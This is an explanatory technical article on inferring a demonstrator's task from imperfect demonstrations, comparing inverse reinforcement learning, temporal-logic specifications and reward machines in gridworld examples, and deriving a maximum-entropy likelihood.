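# Inferring a Demonstrator's Task from Imperfect Demonstrations

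## The problem: what was the demonstrator trying to do?

Task inference from demonstrations means watching a person or machine act and working out what it was trying to achieve. The person or machine is called the *demonstrator*. The observer does not know the demonstrator's task, and the demonstrator may well make mistakes. The problem comes up mostly in robotics, where showing a machine what to do is often easier than writing down the rules, but it also comes up wherever one agent has to anticipate another. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) begins with the example of a car that is turning at a busy intersection and has to guess what the pedestrians and other vehicles intend.

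A failed attempt can still reveal what the demonstrator was trying to do. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) illustrates this with a gridworld, a board of square tiles that a simulated agent crosses one tile at a time. Some tiles are yellow, some are red, and a downward wind sometimes pushes the agent. In the example, the agent heads for a yellow tile, but the wind pushes it off course and it never completes the task. An observer who compares the agent's intended moves with its actual path can tell that the task was to reach yellow while avoiding red, without being told whether the attempt succeeded.

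### Demonstrations and labelled examples

Most theory about learning rules from data assumes labelled examples, which are more convenient than imperfect demonstrations. A *labelled example* is a trace (one complete sequence of states and actions) labelled by whether it satisfies the task. Each label rules out every candidate task that disagrees with it.

A *demonstration* is a full or partial trace of an attempt at a task, with no label to show whether it satisfies the task. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) defines it as an unlabelled path with a bias towards satisfying some unknown task, so it may not actually satisfy that task. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why. The robot may slip and break a rule by accident, or the observer may have only the first part of the path, perhaps because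 the robot is still moving.

Mistaking demonstrations for positive examples can therefore mislead a learner. In an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, the demonstrator gives six unlabelled demonstrations of a task with a limit of ten time steps. In one, it keeps slipping and runs out of time, so a learner that took all six for successes would have to reject the true task immediately.

The routes a demonstrator passed up are evidence about its task. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that tries to move left, slips into a blue water tile, visits a brown drying tile and then starts moving down, where the record stops. A more direct route to the yellow recharging tile was open. Ignoring that route would be strange if the agent only wanted to recharge, but much less strange if it had to dry off first. This reasoning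 depends on knowing which routes existed and how risky they were, so an observer needs a model of the environment to learn anything from a demonstration, but not to learn from a labelled example.

### The parts of the inference

The *dynamics* are the environment without a goal. They consist of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and the probability of landing in each state after taking a given action in a given state. The running example is a gridworld with 64 tiles and four moves, where the wind pushes the demonstrator down with probability 1/32, regardless of the move it chose.

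A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and the reward of a trace is the sum of these numbers along it. A *specification* is coarser. It is the set of traces that count as success, or equivalently, a reward of 1 for any whole trace in the set and 0 for any other trace.

There are too many specifications to consider them all. With four actions and two possible wind outcomes at each step, ten steps allow up to (4 × 2)¹⁰ traces, about a billion, and every subset of those traces is a specification. So the inference considers only a *candidate class* of specifications that someone has chosen (the papers call it a concept class). The class might contain every specification that a short logical formula can express.

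Bayes' rule then does the weighing. Write *M* for the dynamics, *X* for the demonstrations and *φ* for a candidate:

P(*φ* | *X*, *M*) ∝ P(*X* | *φ*, *M*) × P(*φ*)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of the candidate before we see the data. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that a demonstrator with task *φ* would have produced these demonstrations. Their product, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one, is the *posterior*.

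To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose there are two candidate tasks. The plain task is to reach yellow and avoid red. The drying task adds that the demonstrator must dry off after water before it recharges. The plain task is simpler, so it gets a prior of 0.8 and the drying task gets 0.2. The demonstrator slips into the water and makes the detour to the brown tile. Suppose a demonstrator with the plain task would make this detour 5% of the time, and one with the drying task 60%. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the plain task and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the drying task, so the drying task has a posterior of 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%. A second, independent demonstration with the same detour would raise it to about 97%.

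The probability of the slip, 1/32, multiplies both products, so it cancels. The evidence about the task comes from what the demonstrator does after being blown into the water, not from the slip. The result depends heavily on the 5%, which came from an assumption about how often the demonstrator wanders. If the observer instead assumes that the demonstrator drifts over to the brown tile 30% of the time for no reason, the drying task has a probability of only one third after the same detour.

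Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia define the formal problem as finding the candidate specification that maximizes likelihood times prior, given the dynamics, the demonstrations, a class of candidates and a prior over that class. They add that the problem is ill-posed until someone defines the likelihood by specifying how a demonstrator with a given task behaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte seeks a distribution over specifications rather than a single best one, since several may plausibly explain the same behaviour.

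Many of the methods come from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be roughly optimal for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions can make an observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this ambiguity by putting a prior on reward functions and computing a posterior. Their demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to exp(*αQ*\*), where *Q*\* is the expected total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The *rationality coefficient* *α* sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned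 probabilities to whole paths instead. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the observed behaviour on average. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this makes a path exponentially more probable as its reward grows. The approach scales to large problems. A survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, built from 110 million Google Maps trips. Specification inference uses the likelihoods from IRL but not the reward function, because a sum of numbers attached to tiles takes no account of the order in which the demonstrator visits them.

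### A task that needs a memory

The running example goes back to *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017). The demonstrator must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, and must never touch a red tile, which is lava. If it steps in blue water, it must step on a brown drying tile before it recharges, so the order in which it visits tiles matters.

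A trace that passes blue, brown and yellow in that order succeeds, but one that passes brown, blue and yellow does not, even though both contain the same colours and end on the same kind of tile. The task is *non-Markovian* because whether the demonstrator may step on yellow depends on the history as well as on the demonstrator's current position.

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules of this kind. It adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". *Always* not red is the lava rule. *Eventually* yellow is the recharging rule. The drying rule uses *until*: always, after blue, no yellow until brown, and if no brown tile follows then no yellow at all. The 2017 paper looks backward from the present instead, with the operators *historically* (H, true at every step so far), *once* (P, true at some step so far) and *since* (S). In that notation the drying rule is

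H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

Whenever the demonstrator is on yellow and has previously been on blue, it has been on brown since it was last on blue.

A *finite automaton* expresses the same thing as a machine. It has a fixed number of memory states, reads the colours one by one, changes state according to a table, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. To build one for this task, ask which facts about the past could still affect the verdict. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two for the drying rule, namely whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged while wet. The other rules add whether it has touched lava and whether it has recharged at all. Touching lava and recharging while wet both end in irreversible failure, so one "failed" state covers them both. Five memory states remain:

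| Memory state | Red | Blue | Brown | Yellow | Success if the trace ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, not recharged (start) | Failed | Wet, not recharged | No change | Dry, recharged | No |
| Wet, not recharged | Failed | No change | Dry, not recharged | Failed | No |
| Dry, recharged | Failed | Wet, recharged | No change | No change | Yes |
| Wet, recharged | Failed | No change | Dry, recharged | Failed | Yes |
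| Failed | No change | No change | No change | No change | No |

White tiles don't change the automaton's state. Stepping on blue and then yellow moves it from the start state to "wet, not recharged" and then to "failed". Stepping on blue and then brown returns it to the start state, which isn't success because the demonstrator has yet to recharge. The automaton doesn't need to track anything else about the past, such as how long the walk took, which water tile the demonstrator stepped on, or how many times the demonstrator dried off. With a ten-step limit like the one in the 2019 experiment, it would also have to count steps.

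Someone who already knows the rule can easily write the table, but the observer doesn't know the rule and so can't know beforehand that wetness is worth remembering. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues list this ignorance among the main difficulties of the problem, along with the infinite number of possible tasks.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the record shows the demonstrator stepping into water and then onto a yellow tile, with no brown tile in between. The task may have no drying rule, or it may have one and something went wrong, which could happen in four quite different ways.

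The demonstrator may have chosen badly this time. Ramachandran and Amir's exponential formula covers such *random wrong actions* by allowing any action to occur but making worse ones less likely. The formula treats choices as independent given the reward, so these errors tend to average out over many demonstrations.

The demonstrator may instead have been heading for the brown tile when a gust of wind pushed it onto the yellow one. An error like this, caused by the environment, is a *slip*. The observer can see a slip directly if the record includes both the chosen action and the resulting state, as the traces of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia do. A demonstrator that knows about the wind will also plan for it, for example by keeping some distance from the lava. Even a failed attempt can provide evidence for the true task if it shows how the demonstrator corrects its course.

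*Patterned mistakes* are harder to handle. Vazquez-Chanlatte adopts a definition of purposeful behaviour with three parts: a desire for some outcome, a belief that certain behaviour will bring it about, and the behaviour itself. The observer sees only the behaviour. If the demonstrator wrongly believes that one step on a white tile is enough to dry it, it will recharge wet every time and think it has done well. Planning only a few steps ahead also causes patterned mistakes. One of the simulated agents on which Ramachandran and Amir tested their method maximised its reward over a limited number of coming steps and ignored later ones. A bias, such as always turning left at a fork, would be a third source.

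More demonstrations from someone with the same false belief do not solve this problem. If the likelihood assumes that the belief is true, each one adds evidence for the wrong task. Inferring the belief instead is sometimes possible. Rawat and Rust cite a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. This was possible because the goal was known (the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise), whereas in task inference the goal is what has to be inferred.

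The demonstrator may also have done everything right, including the brown tile, but the sensor missed it. *Faults in the recording* are routine outside simulations. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The readings were sparse, so they had to estimate which roads the cabs had taken. They then split the record into about 13,000 trips, using a time threshold to decide where a cab had stopped, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. The threshold determines where one attempt ends and the next begins. Because a specification is evaluated on whole traces, a cut in the wrong place can turn a success into a failure.

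These errors can occur together, and a single trace will often fit several of them. Slips are the easiest of the four for the observer to account for, at least where the dynamics are known. Random errors require some estimate of how careful the demonstrator is. Patterned mistakes are much harder to account for because they require a theory of this particular demonstrator.

### The decisions, in order

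Someone who sets out to infer a task has to take these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the kind of object to infer: a reward function or a specification, and for a specification the language that will express it.
2. Model the errors. This supplies the likelihood, and every kind of error left out of it will come back as apparent evidence about the task.
3. Set the candidate class and the prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia regard good priors as essential if the method is to work from only one or two demonstrations.
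4. Search. The class of all finite automata is infinite, so nobody can score every member, and the search has to find probable candidates without visiting most of the others.
5. Test the result, and ask for more evidence where the surviving candidates disagree.
6. Decide how to act on a posterior that may still be spread over several tasks, some of which forbid what others require.

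## Choosing what to infer: a reward function or a specification

A specification is a reward of 1 or 0 on a whole trace, so in principle the good methods that already exist for IRL can be applied to it. IRL requires the reward to depend only on the current state. A specification meets this requirement if the state is the entire history so far, instead of the current tile, and the reward is given at the last step, when the history is complete. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use this construction, which they call unrolling, to define their likelihood. However, it causes difficulties in computation and in searching for the task.

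### Where the reduction breaks down

Someone who already knows the task can add only the memory it needs. In the running example, pairing each of the 64 tiles with each of the five memory states gives 320 combined states and an ordinary reward problem. Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn to maximise a reward, routinely do this. But in IRL the reward is unknown, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out, and an observer who thinks to record wetness has already guessed half of the drying rule.

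Leaving the memory out doesn't work either. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites experiments by Memarian and colleagues in which standard IRL without memory did badly on history-dependent tasks and often returned no reward at all. This could happen because a single number for a yellow tile has to account for a demonstrator who recharges there when dry but walks past it when wet.

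Adding the whole history is safe but takes a lot of computation. A naive calculation goes through every complete history for each candidate task. The running example has up to about a billion histories at ten steps, and each further step multiplies that number by eight. An observer who knew the right five memory states would need only 320 × 10 = 3,200 combinations of tile, memory and time. The observer can close much of this gap by compressing histories that lead to the same outcomes, which the section on slips covers.

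Unrolling also removes any basis for generalising. Every complete history is now a separate state that could have its own reward, so six demonstrations provide evidence about only six of the billion histories. Specification inference relies on the candidate class to relate histories to one another. If the only candidates are short formulas about colours, one detour to a brown tile is evidence about every other history in which the demonstrator gets wet.

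The usual search method does not work when the candidates are formulas, though. Many IRL methods give each feature a weight, say −0.5 for lava, and adjust the weights a little at a time until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations. Small adjustments cannot turn "dry off before recharging" into "recharge before drying off". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score a candidate by its demonstrated success rate (the share of demonstrations that satisfy it) and its chance success rate (the probability that random actions would satisfy it). Neither has a well-defined gradient, so they could not use gradient descent. The reduction to IRL therefore provides a likelihood but no practical way to find the formulas that score well on it.

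### A reward that leads into lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give another argument against rewards, which applies even to tasks that need no memory. They removed the water and drying tiles from their gridworld, leaving the task of reaching a yellow charging tile while avoiding red lava tiles. They then ran maximum entropy IRL with three features: whether the tile is red, whether it is yellow, and whether the agent is wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, which multiplies a reward's value by 0.69 for each step of delay, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. Next they removed one charging tile in the top left corner and kept the same reward and discount factor. A safe route to another charging tile still existed, but the route with the highest discounted reward now ran through the lava.

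Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that reaching yellow is worth 10 and ends the walk, and that each step on lava carries a penalty of 1. In the original world, there is a yellow tile three steps away with no lava in between, and going there is worth 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 3.3. Once that tile is gone, a four-step route with lava on the second step is worth 10 × 0.69⁴ − 0.69² ≈ 1.8, and a safe route of eight steps is worth 10 × 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.5, so the agent walks through the lava. With a penalty of 4, it would have taken the safe route. But both penalties lead to the same best route in the original world, so demonstrations from that world provide little evidence about which is right.

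The specification "reach yellow and never touch red" gives 0 to every trace that touches lava, so saving time can't make up for touching it. This helps only if the observer has inferred the lava rule, and an observer who never saw the demonstrator near lava may not have.

The lava case is a single hand-built gridworld with a very steep discount, under which a reward ten steps away keeps only about 2% of its value. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that other discount factors would have avoided the failure, but they object that a person would have to notice the problem and tune the discount by hand, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. That seems fair, but the example shows only that learned rewards can fail in this way and gives no idea how often they do.

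### Adding rewards and joining specifications

Tasks often have several parts, and an observer may want to learn them separately. Specifications combine by simple rules. Given two specifications *φ*₁ and *φ*₂, "*φ*₁ and *φ*₂" assigns a trace the smaller of its two values, which is 1 only when both are 1. "*φ*₁ or *φ*₂" assigns the larger value, and "if *φ*₁, then *φ*₂" assigns the larger of 1 − *φ*₁ and *φ*₂.

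Rewards have no such rule and are usually combined as a weighted sum. Suppose one reward gives 10 for recharging and another takes away 6 for recharging while wet. An agent that maximises the sum still gains 4 by recharging wet, and it will do so whenever the detour to a brown tile would reduce its total reward by more than 6. Whether this happens depends on the scales of the two rewards and on the discount factor, which nobody chose with the combination in mind. Some methods combine policies learned for separate rewards, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that these only limit how far the result falls short of optimising both, so the combined agent can still enter a red tile.

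In the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot already had the task of recharging and avoiding lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey an extra rule, that the robot should not recharge while wet. Each of the 930 candidate specifications joined the known task by "and" to a possible extra rule, such as that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The most probable candidate added exactly the rule the operator meant to convey, and no one had to set a weight to combine it with the known task.

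The combination was useful because some routes in the gridworld satisfied both specifications. Two specifications that are each achievable may have no trace in common, in which case their conjunction assigns 0 to every trace and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. A weighted sum would at least leave the agent with a second-best option.

### The two Bayesian problems side by side

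| | Inferring a reward function | Inferring a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | Numbers for states or weights for features, usually continuous | Formulas or automata, each of which picks out a set of traces |
| Prior | A density over numbers, for instance one that favours values near zero | A probability for each candidate, for instance one that favours short formulas |
| Likelihood | Actions with a higher expected total reward are more probable | Actions with a higher chance of completing the task are more probable |
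| Posterior | A distribution over reward functions, whose mean is another reward function | A distribution over candidates, whose mean is generally not a candidate |
| What the data leave open | Scale, shaping, and trade-offs that never came up | Candidates that agree on every trace possible in the observed environment |
| Use in a new environment | The numbers carry over, but the trade-offs they produce may change | The formula carries over, and the set of successful traces has to be worked out again |

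The likelihoods for reward functions and specifications are more similar than they may appear in the table. Topper and colleagues write out the likelihood for rewards. When we compare two reward functions, the dynamics cancel, as the slip did in the drying example, leaving Ramachandran and Amir's exponential formula applied to every step. A similar formula works for specifications because, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected total reward is the probability of success.

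A more important difference lies in how people set the rationality coefficient. Topper and colleagues fix it at 50 in all their experiments. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fit it separately for each candidate, so that the modelled demonstrator satisfies the candidate as often as the real demonstrations do. It follows that almost any two values for success and failure give the same likelihood. Let success be worth *a* and failure *b*, and let *p* be the probability of success. The expected reward is then

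*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

As long as the rewards *a* and *b* differ, each success probability *p* corresponds to exactly one expected reward, so a policy that matches the demonstrations on one reward scale also matches them on the other. We therefore don't have to decide how much success is worth. If success is worth 10 and failure −5, the difference between them is 15 instead of 1, and the fitted coefficient is fifteen times smaller. This doesn't extend to rewards with three or more values, because a single coefficient can compensate for a change of scale but not for a change in the relative rewards of lava and yellow.

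The mean of the reward posterior matters because an agent that optimises it minimises expected loss, a result Topper and colleagues cite from Ramachandran and Amir. Averaging two specifications gives each trace a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the trace is a success. This number is useful, but it isn't a task that anyone could have had in mind, and computing it may take far more memory than computing any single candidate.

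Even unlimited data would leave some questions open in both problems. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the rationality coefficient. *Shaping* can change the reward of every tile without changing which behaviour is best. It assigns each tile an arbitrary number, and at each step it adds the new tile's discounted number to the reward and subtracts the old tile's number. Along a trace, these changes cancel except at the two ends. Rawat and Rust similarly note that matching the expert's feature totals (how much lava and how much yellow it encounters on average, with later steps discounted) is enough to imitate the expert but doesn't determine the weights.

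With specifications, the ambiguity comes from the environment. In a gridworld without water, exactly the same traces satisfy "reach yellow and avoid red" with or without the drying rule. The two specifications therefore have equal likelihoods no matter how many demonstrations the observer sees, and only the prior can separate them. If someone adds a water tile, a trace can satisfy the specification without the drying rule and violate the one with it.

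A new environment exposes the ambiguity in rewards too. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that observing the expert in several environments guarantees transfer, even without fully identifying the reward, if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. Roughly, this means that no environment behaves like a mixture of the others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, address the case where such data aren't available. They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and plan as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit, because their setting has no probability distribution over rewards.

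A worst-case rule need not be cautious. In the invented lava example, suppose the data allow a lava cost of either 1 or 5. Taking the lava route loses about 0.6 if the true cost is 5, and taking the safe route loses about 1.3 if the true cost is 1, so the rule favours the lava route. A Bayesian who gave the two costs equal probability would plan with their mean, 3, and also take the lava route. If the lava is really forbidden, the mistake is in the hypothesis space, which contains only finite costs that a good enough shortcut can outweigh.

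### What a Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning theory often starts from the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this idea for *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on the earlier history. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

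One of their examples is the gridworld task "always move the same direction". There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others. A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two states and must use each of its two actions exactly once. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action twice is optimal as well. A Markov reward can't make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another, but an automaton can easily do this by remembering the earlier choice. For the gridworld task, it needs six states: a start state, one memory state for each direction and a failed state.

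These exceptions also arise when tasks are drawn at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The algorithm needs the task as input, so it helps a designer who knows the task but not an observer who is trying to discover it.

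Another of their theorems, on transfer, shows that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even though the environments share states and actions. The lava case is probably milder. A large enough penalty for lava would presumably have worked both with and without the missing charging tile, but the demonstrations didn't determine how large it had to be.

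*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express, but no general test for identifying such tasks. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. Switching to specifications doesn't help with risk, because a specification applies to one trace at a time and risk depends on how outcomes vary over many attempts.

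### Degrees and trade-offs

The best argument for rewards is that many tasks can go more or less well. In one example from Abel and colleagues, a small grid has a goal tile and a fire tile. If the task is just to reach the goal, then walking into the fire and standing still forever are both failures, and the task description gives no basis for preferring one to the other. Abel and colleagues argue that an adequate account of a task should be able to rank such failures.

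This matters for inference because demonstrators do fail. Suppose a demonstrator has two steps left and can no longer reach any yellow tile. Under the specification, every action now leads to a score of 0, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will move at random, perhaps into lava. A real demonstrator would probably keep avoiding the lava, but an observer using a 0/1 task would have to treat this caution as a coincidence.

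Topper and colleagues built a task in which success comes in degrees. The agent must carry coffee to an office without bumping into any decorations, and it earns 1 for weak coffee and 2 for strong coffee, which come from different machines. The specification "deliver coffee" does not distinguish weak coffee from strong, and "deliver strong coffee" counts delivering weak coffee as no better than delivering none. Neither accounts for a demonstrator who usually fetches strong coffee but settles for weak when the strong-coffee machine is far away.

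Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that a specification cannot encode "run as fast as possible", but suggest replacing it with "win the race". If there is some probability of entering a losing state at every step, an agent whose only goal is to win will run as fast as it can. For example, with a 5% risk of losing at each step, the probability of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for a ten-step run and 0.95¹², or about 54%, for a twelve-step run.

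The replacement works, but which route it favors depends on the 5% risk per step. A shortcut that takes eight steps and has a 10% chance of a fall that ends the race would succeed with probability 0.95⁸ × 0.9, or about 60%, so it beats the twelve-step run, which succeeds 54% of the time. If the risk per step were 1%, the shortcut would lose to the twelve-step run by 83% to 89%. The risk per step therefore sets how much danger is acceptable to save a second, which is the kind of trade-off that a reward expresses. It also acts as a discount factor, since Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia model discounting as a fixed chance that the episode ends at each step.

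The same device works for any task with degrees of success, as long as the total reward is bounded. We can rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each as a probability of success, so that a weak coffee succeeds half the time. This is mathematically valid, but no random event in the office decides whether the coffee succeeds. An observer would have to infer this invented probability from behaviour, which amounts to inferring a reward. The reply from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues is convincing when the environment supplies the risk, for example through a rival runner whose speed the observer can measure, but much weaker when someone has to invent the risk to explain the behaviour.

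### Reward machines as a middle course

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that outputs a numerical reward each time it reads the label of an environment state, such as the colour of a tile. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward becomes Markovian once we pair the state of the environment with the state of the machine, so standard algorithms apply to the pair. An automaton for a specification is the special case in which the reward is 1 for finishing in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For their coffee task, Topper and colleagues use a machine with four memory states, enough to keep track of which coffee the agent is carrying.

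Topper and colleagues infer such machines from behaviour alone, using Bayes' rule. A demonstration now has to include the labels the demonstrator has seen so far, as well as its state and action. Those labels determine each candidate machine's memory state, and given that state, the exponential likelihood applies as usual. They could not see what averaging two machines would mean, so they search for the most probable one.

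Agents trained on the inferred machines did at least as well as the demonstrators. In the coffee task, the noisy demonstrator earned 1.37 on average, whereas the agent earned 2.0. In a version of the recharging task, both earned 1.0. But the method needed 300 demonstrations of 100 steps for the coffee task and 1,000 demonstrations of 25 steps for the recharging task, whereas the specification experiment used five demonstrations. Topper and colleagues also assumed that the number of memory states and the possible reward values were known. They tested each agent in the gridworld that the demonstrations came from, where a wrong machine can do as well as the right one. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the method is not guaranteed to identify the true machine.

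*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does provide such a guarantee, under stronger assumptions. The observer never sees a reward but knows the dynamics, the label of every state and an upper limit on the number of memory states. The observer also knows the exact probability of each action in the demonstrator's policy after every sequence of labels up to some length, rather than seeing only a few demonstrations. That policy must be optimal for a reward with a bonus for randomness, which makes the optimal policy unique.

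Their method depends on one observation. If the demonstrator is on the same tile after two different histories and its action probabilities differ, then the machine must be in different memory states. Each such pair of histories becomes a logical constraint, and a solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints. Ordinary IRL then fills in the rewards. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

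number of environment states × (limit on memory states)²

are always long enough. To see why, run the true machine and the inferred one side by side in the environment. There are at most that many combinations of environment state, true memory state and inferred memory state. A longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same place. So if the two machines ever conflict, they already conflict on a history within the limit.

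In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. In one of their examples, the task is to patrol four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 tiles. With at most four memory states, the formula gives 256 steps, but histories of six steps already ruled out every machine except the true one, which remained in six versions that differed only in the names of the memory states.

The guarantee covers only finding a machine that produces the same behaviour in the same environment. Shehab and colleagues give an example in which a robot must stack toy blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 immediately and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer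 cannot tell success from failure by watching what it does next. With a limit of four memory states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the robot's policy. With a limit of three, only one machine fitted, not counting copies with the states renamed, but it had fewer states than the true machine.

The 2025 method needs someone to say which tiles count as room A or as lava. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer these labels together with the reward machine, and the same formula for sufficient length still holds. On a patrol task with 16 tiles, histories of nine steps were enough to recover both, apart from renaming. The constraints in that example covered over 414 million pairs of histories, so they also let the observer choose which histories to ask about.

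Both results assume that the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, but here the demonstrator makes mistakes and we have seen only a few demonstrations. The 2025 paper partly closes this gap by estimating the policy from a finite set of optimal traces and using a solver that tolerates some false constraints. One of its tests uses real data from mice. The 2026 paper leaves open the question of robustness to finite data when the labels are unknown. Neither guarantee covers systematic error. If a demonstrator becomes careless after a long walk, its action probabilities depend on the history, and the method will add a memory state for fatigue as though it were part of the task. Distinguishing fatigue from the task requires assumptions about the demonstrator that we can't infer from behaviour alone.

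A demonstrator may also need memory because it can't see the whole state of its environment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) studies the easier case in which the observer sees the rewards. In one example, an agent must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent perceives only which room it is in. The smallest machine that predicts the reward has two memory states, for before and after the toilet. It leaves out the key, which the agent has to remember to get through the door. If an observer sees behaviour but no rewards, and the record contains only rooms, the key will look like part of the goal, because the agent acts differently once it has it. Including the key in the environment's state avoids this, but the observer has to know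 that the door is locked.

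## Random errors: weighing success against chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived a likelihood that depends on only two numbers for each candidate, its demonstrated success rate and its chance success rate. Their model treats errors as random and assumes that chance events such as the wind hardly affect what the demonstrator does. The next section covers inference without the second assumption.

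### Deriving the likelihood

Start with a demonstrator that has no task and picks every action uniformly at random. With |*A*| possible actions, it produces a trace *ξ* of *T* steps with probability

*u*(*ξ*) = (1/|*A*|)ᵀ × (the product of the transition probabilities along *ξ*)

Adding up *u*(*ξ*) over all the traces that satisfy a specification *φ* gives its chance success rate, *q*.

Now suppose the demonstrator is attempting *φ* and succeeds with probability *p*. That leaves its behaviour wide open, since it might take the same successful route every time or a different one on each attempt. The principle of maximum entropy picks the distribution over traces that adds no preference beyond the known success rate. Ziebart and colleagues argued that any other distribution would favour some paths for reasons that the data don't supply. When actions have random outcomes, their formula rested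 on an approximation, but Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it an exact justification. Among all distributions that match the data, it is the one closest to the dynamics, and for traces of equal length this means the one closest to random actions. They measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(*P* ‖ *u*) = Σ *P*(*ξ*) ln(*P*(*ξ*)/*u*(*ξ*))

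which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

So the problem is to minimise this divergence while keeping the success probability at *p* and the total probability at 1. Lagrange multipliers give the solution

*P*(*ξ* | *φ*) = *u*(*ξ*) × exp(*λφ*(*ξ*)) / *Z*

where *λ* is the rationality coefficient and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a reward function, finding the right weights takes a numerical search. Here *φ*(*ξ*) is either 1 or 0, so the exponential takes only two values. Every successful trace has its chance probability multiplied by one factor, and every failed trace has it multiplied by another. The successful traces had a total probability of *q* and must now have *p*, so their factor is *p*/*q*. By the same reasoning, the factor for failed traces is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*):

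*P*(*ξ* | *φ*) = *u*(*ξ*) × *p*/*q* if *ξ* succeeds

*P*(*ξ* | *φ*) = *u*(*ξ*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if *ξ* fails

For example, suppose 100 traces are equally likely by chance and five of them satisfy the task. If the demonstrator succeeds 80% of the time, each successful trace has a probability of 16% and each of the 95 failures has a probability of about 0.2%.

Vazquez-Chanlatte also works out the coefficient:

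*λ* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

It is zero for a demonstrator that does no better than chance and about 4.3 in the example. Finding it requires no search.

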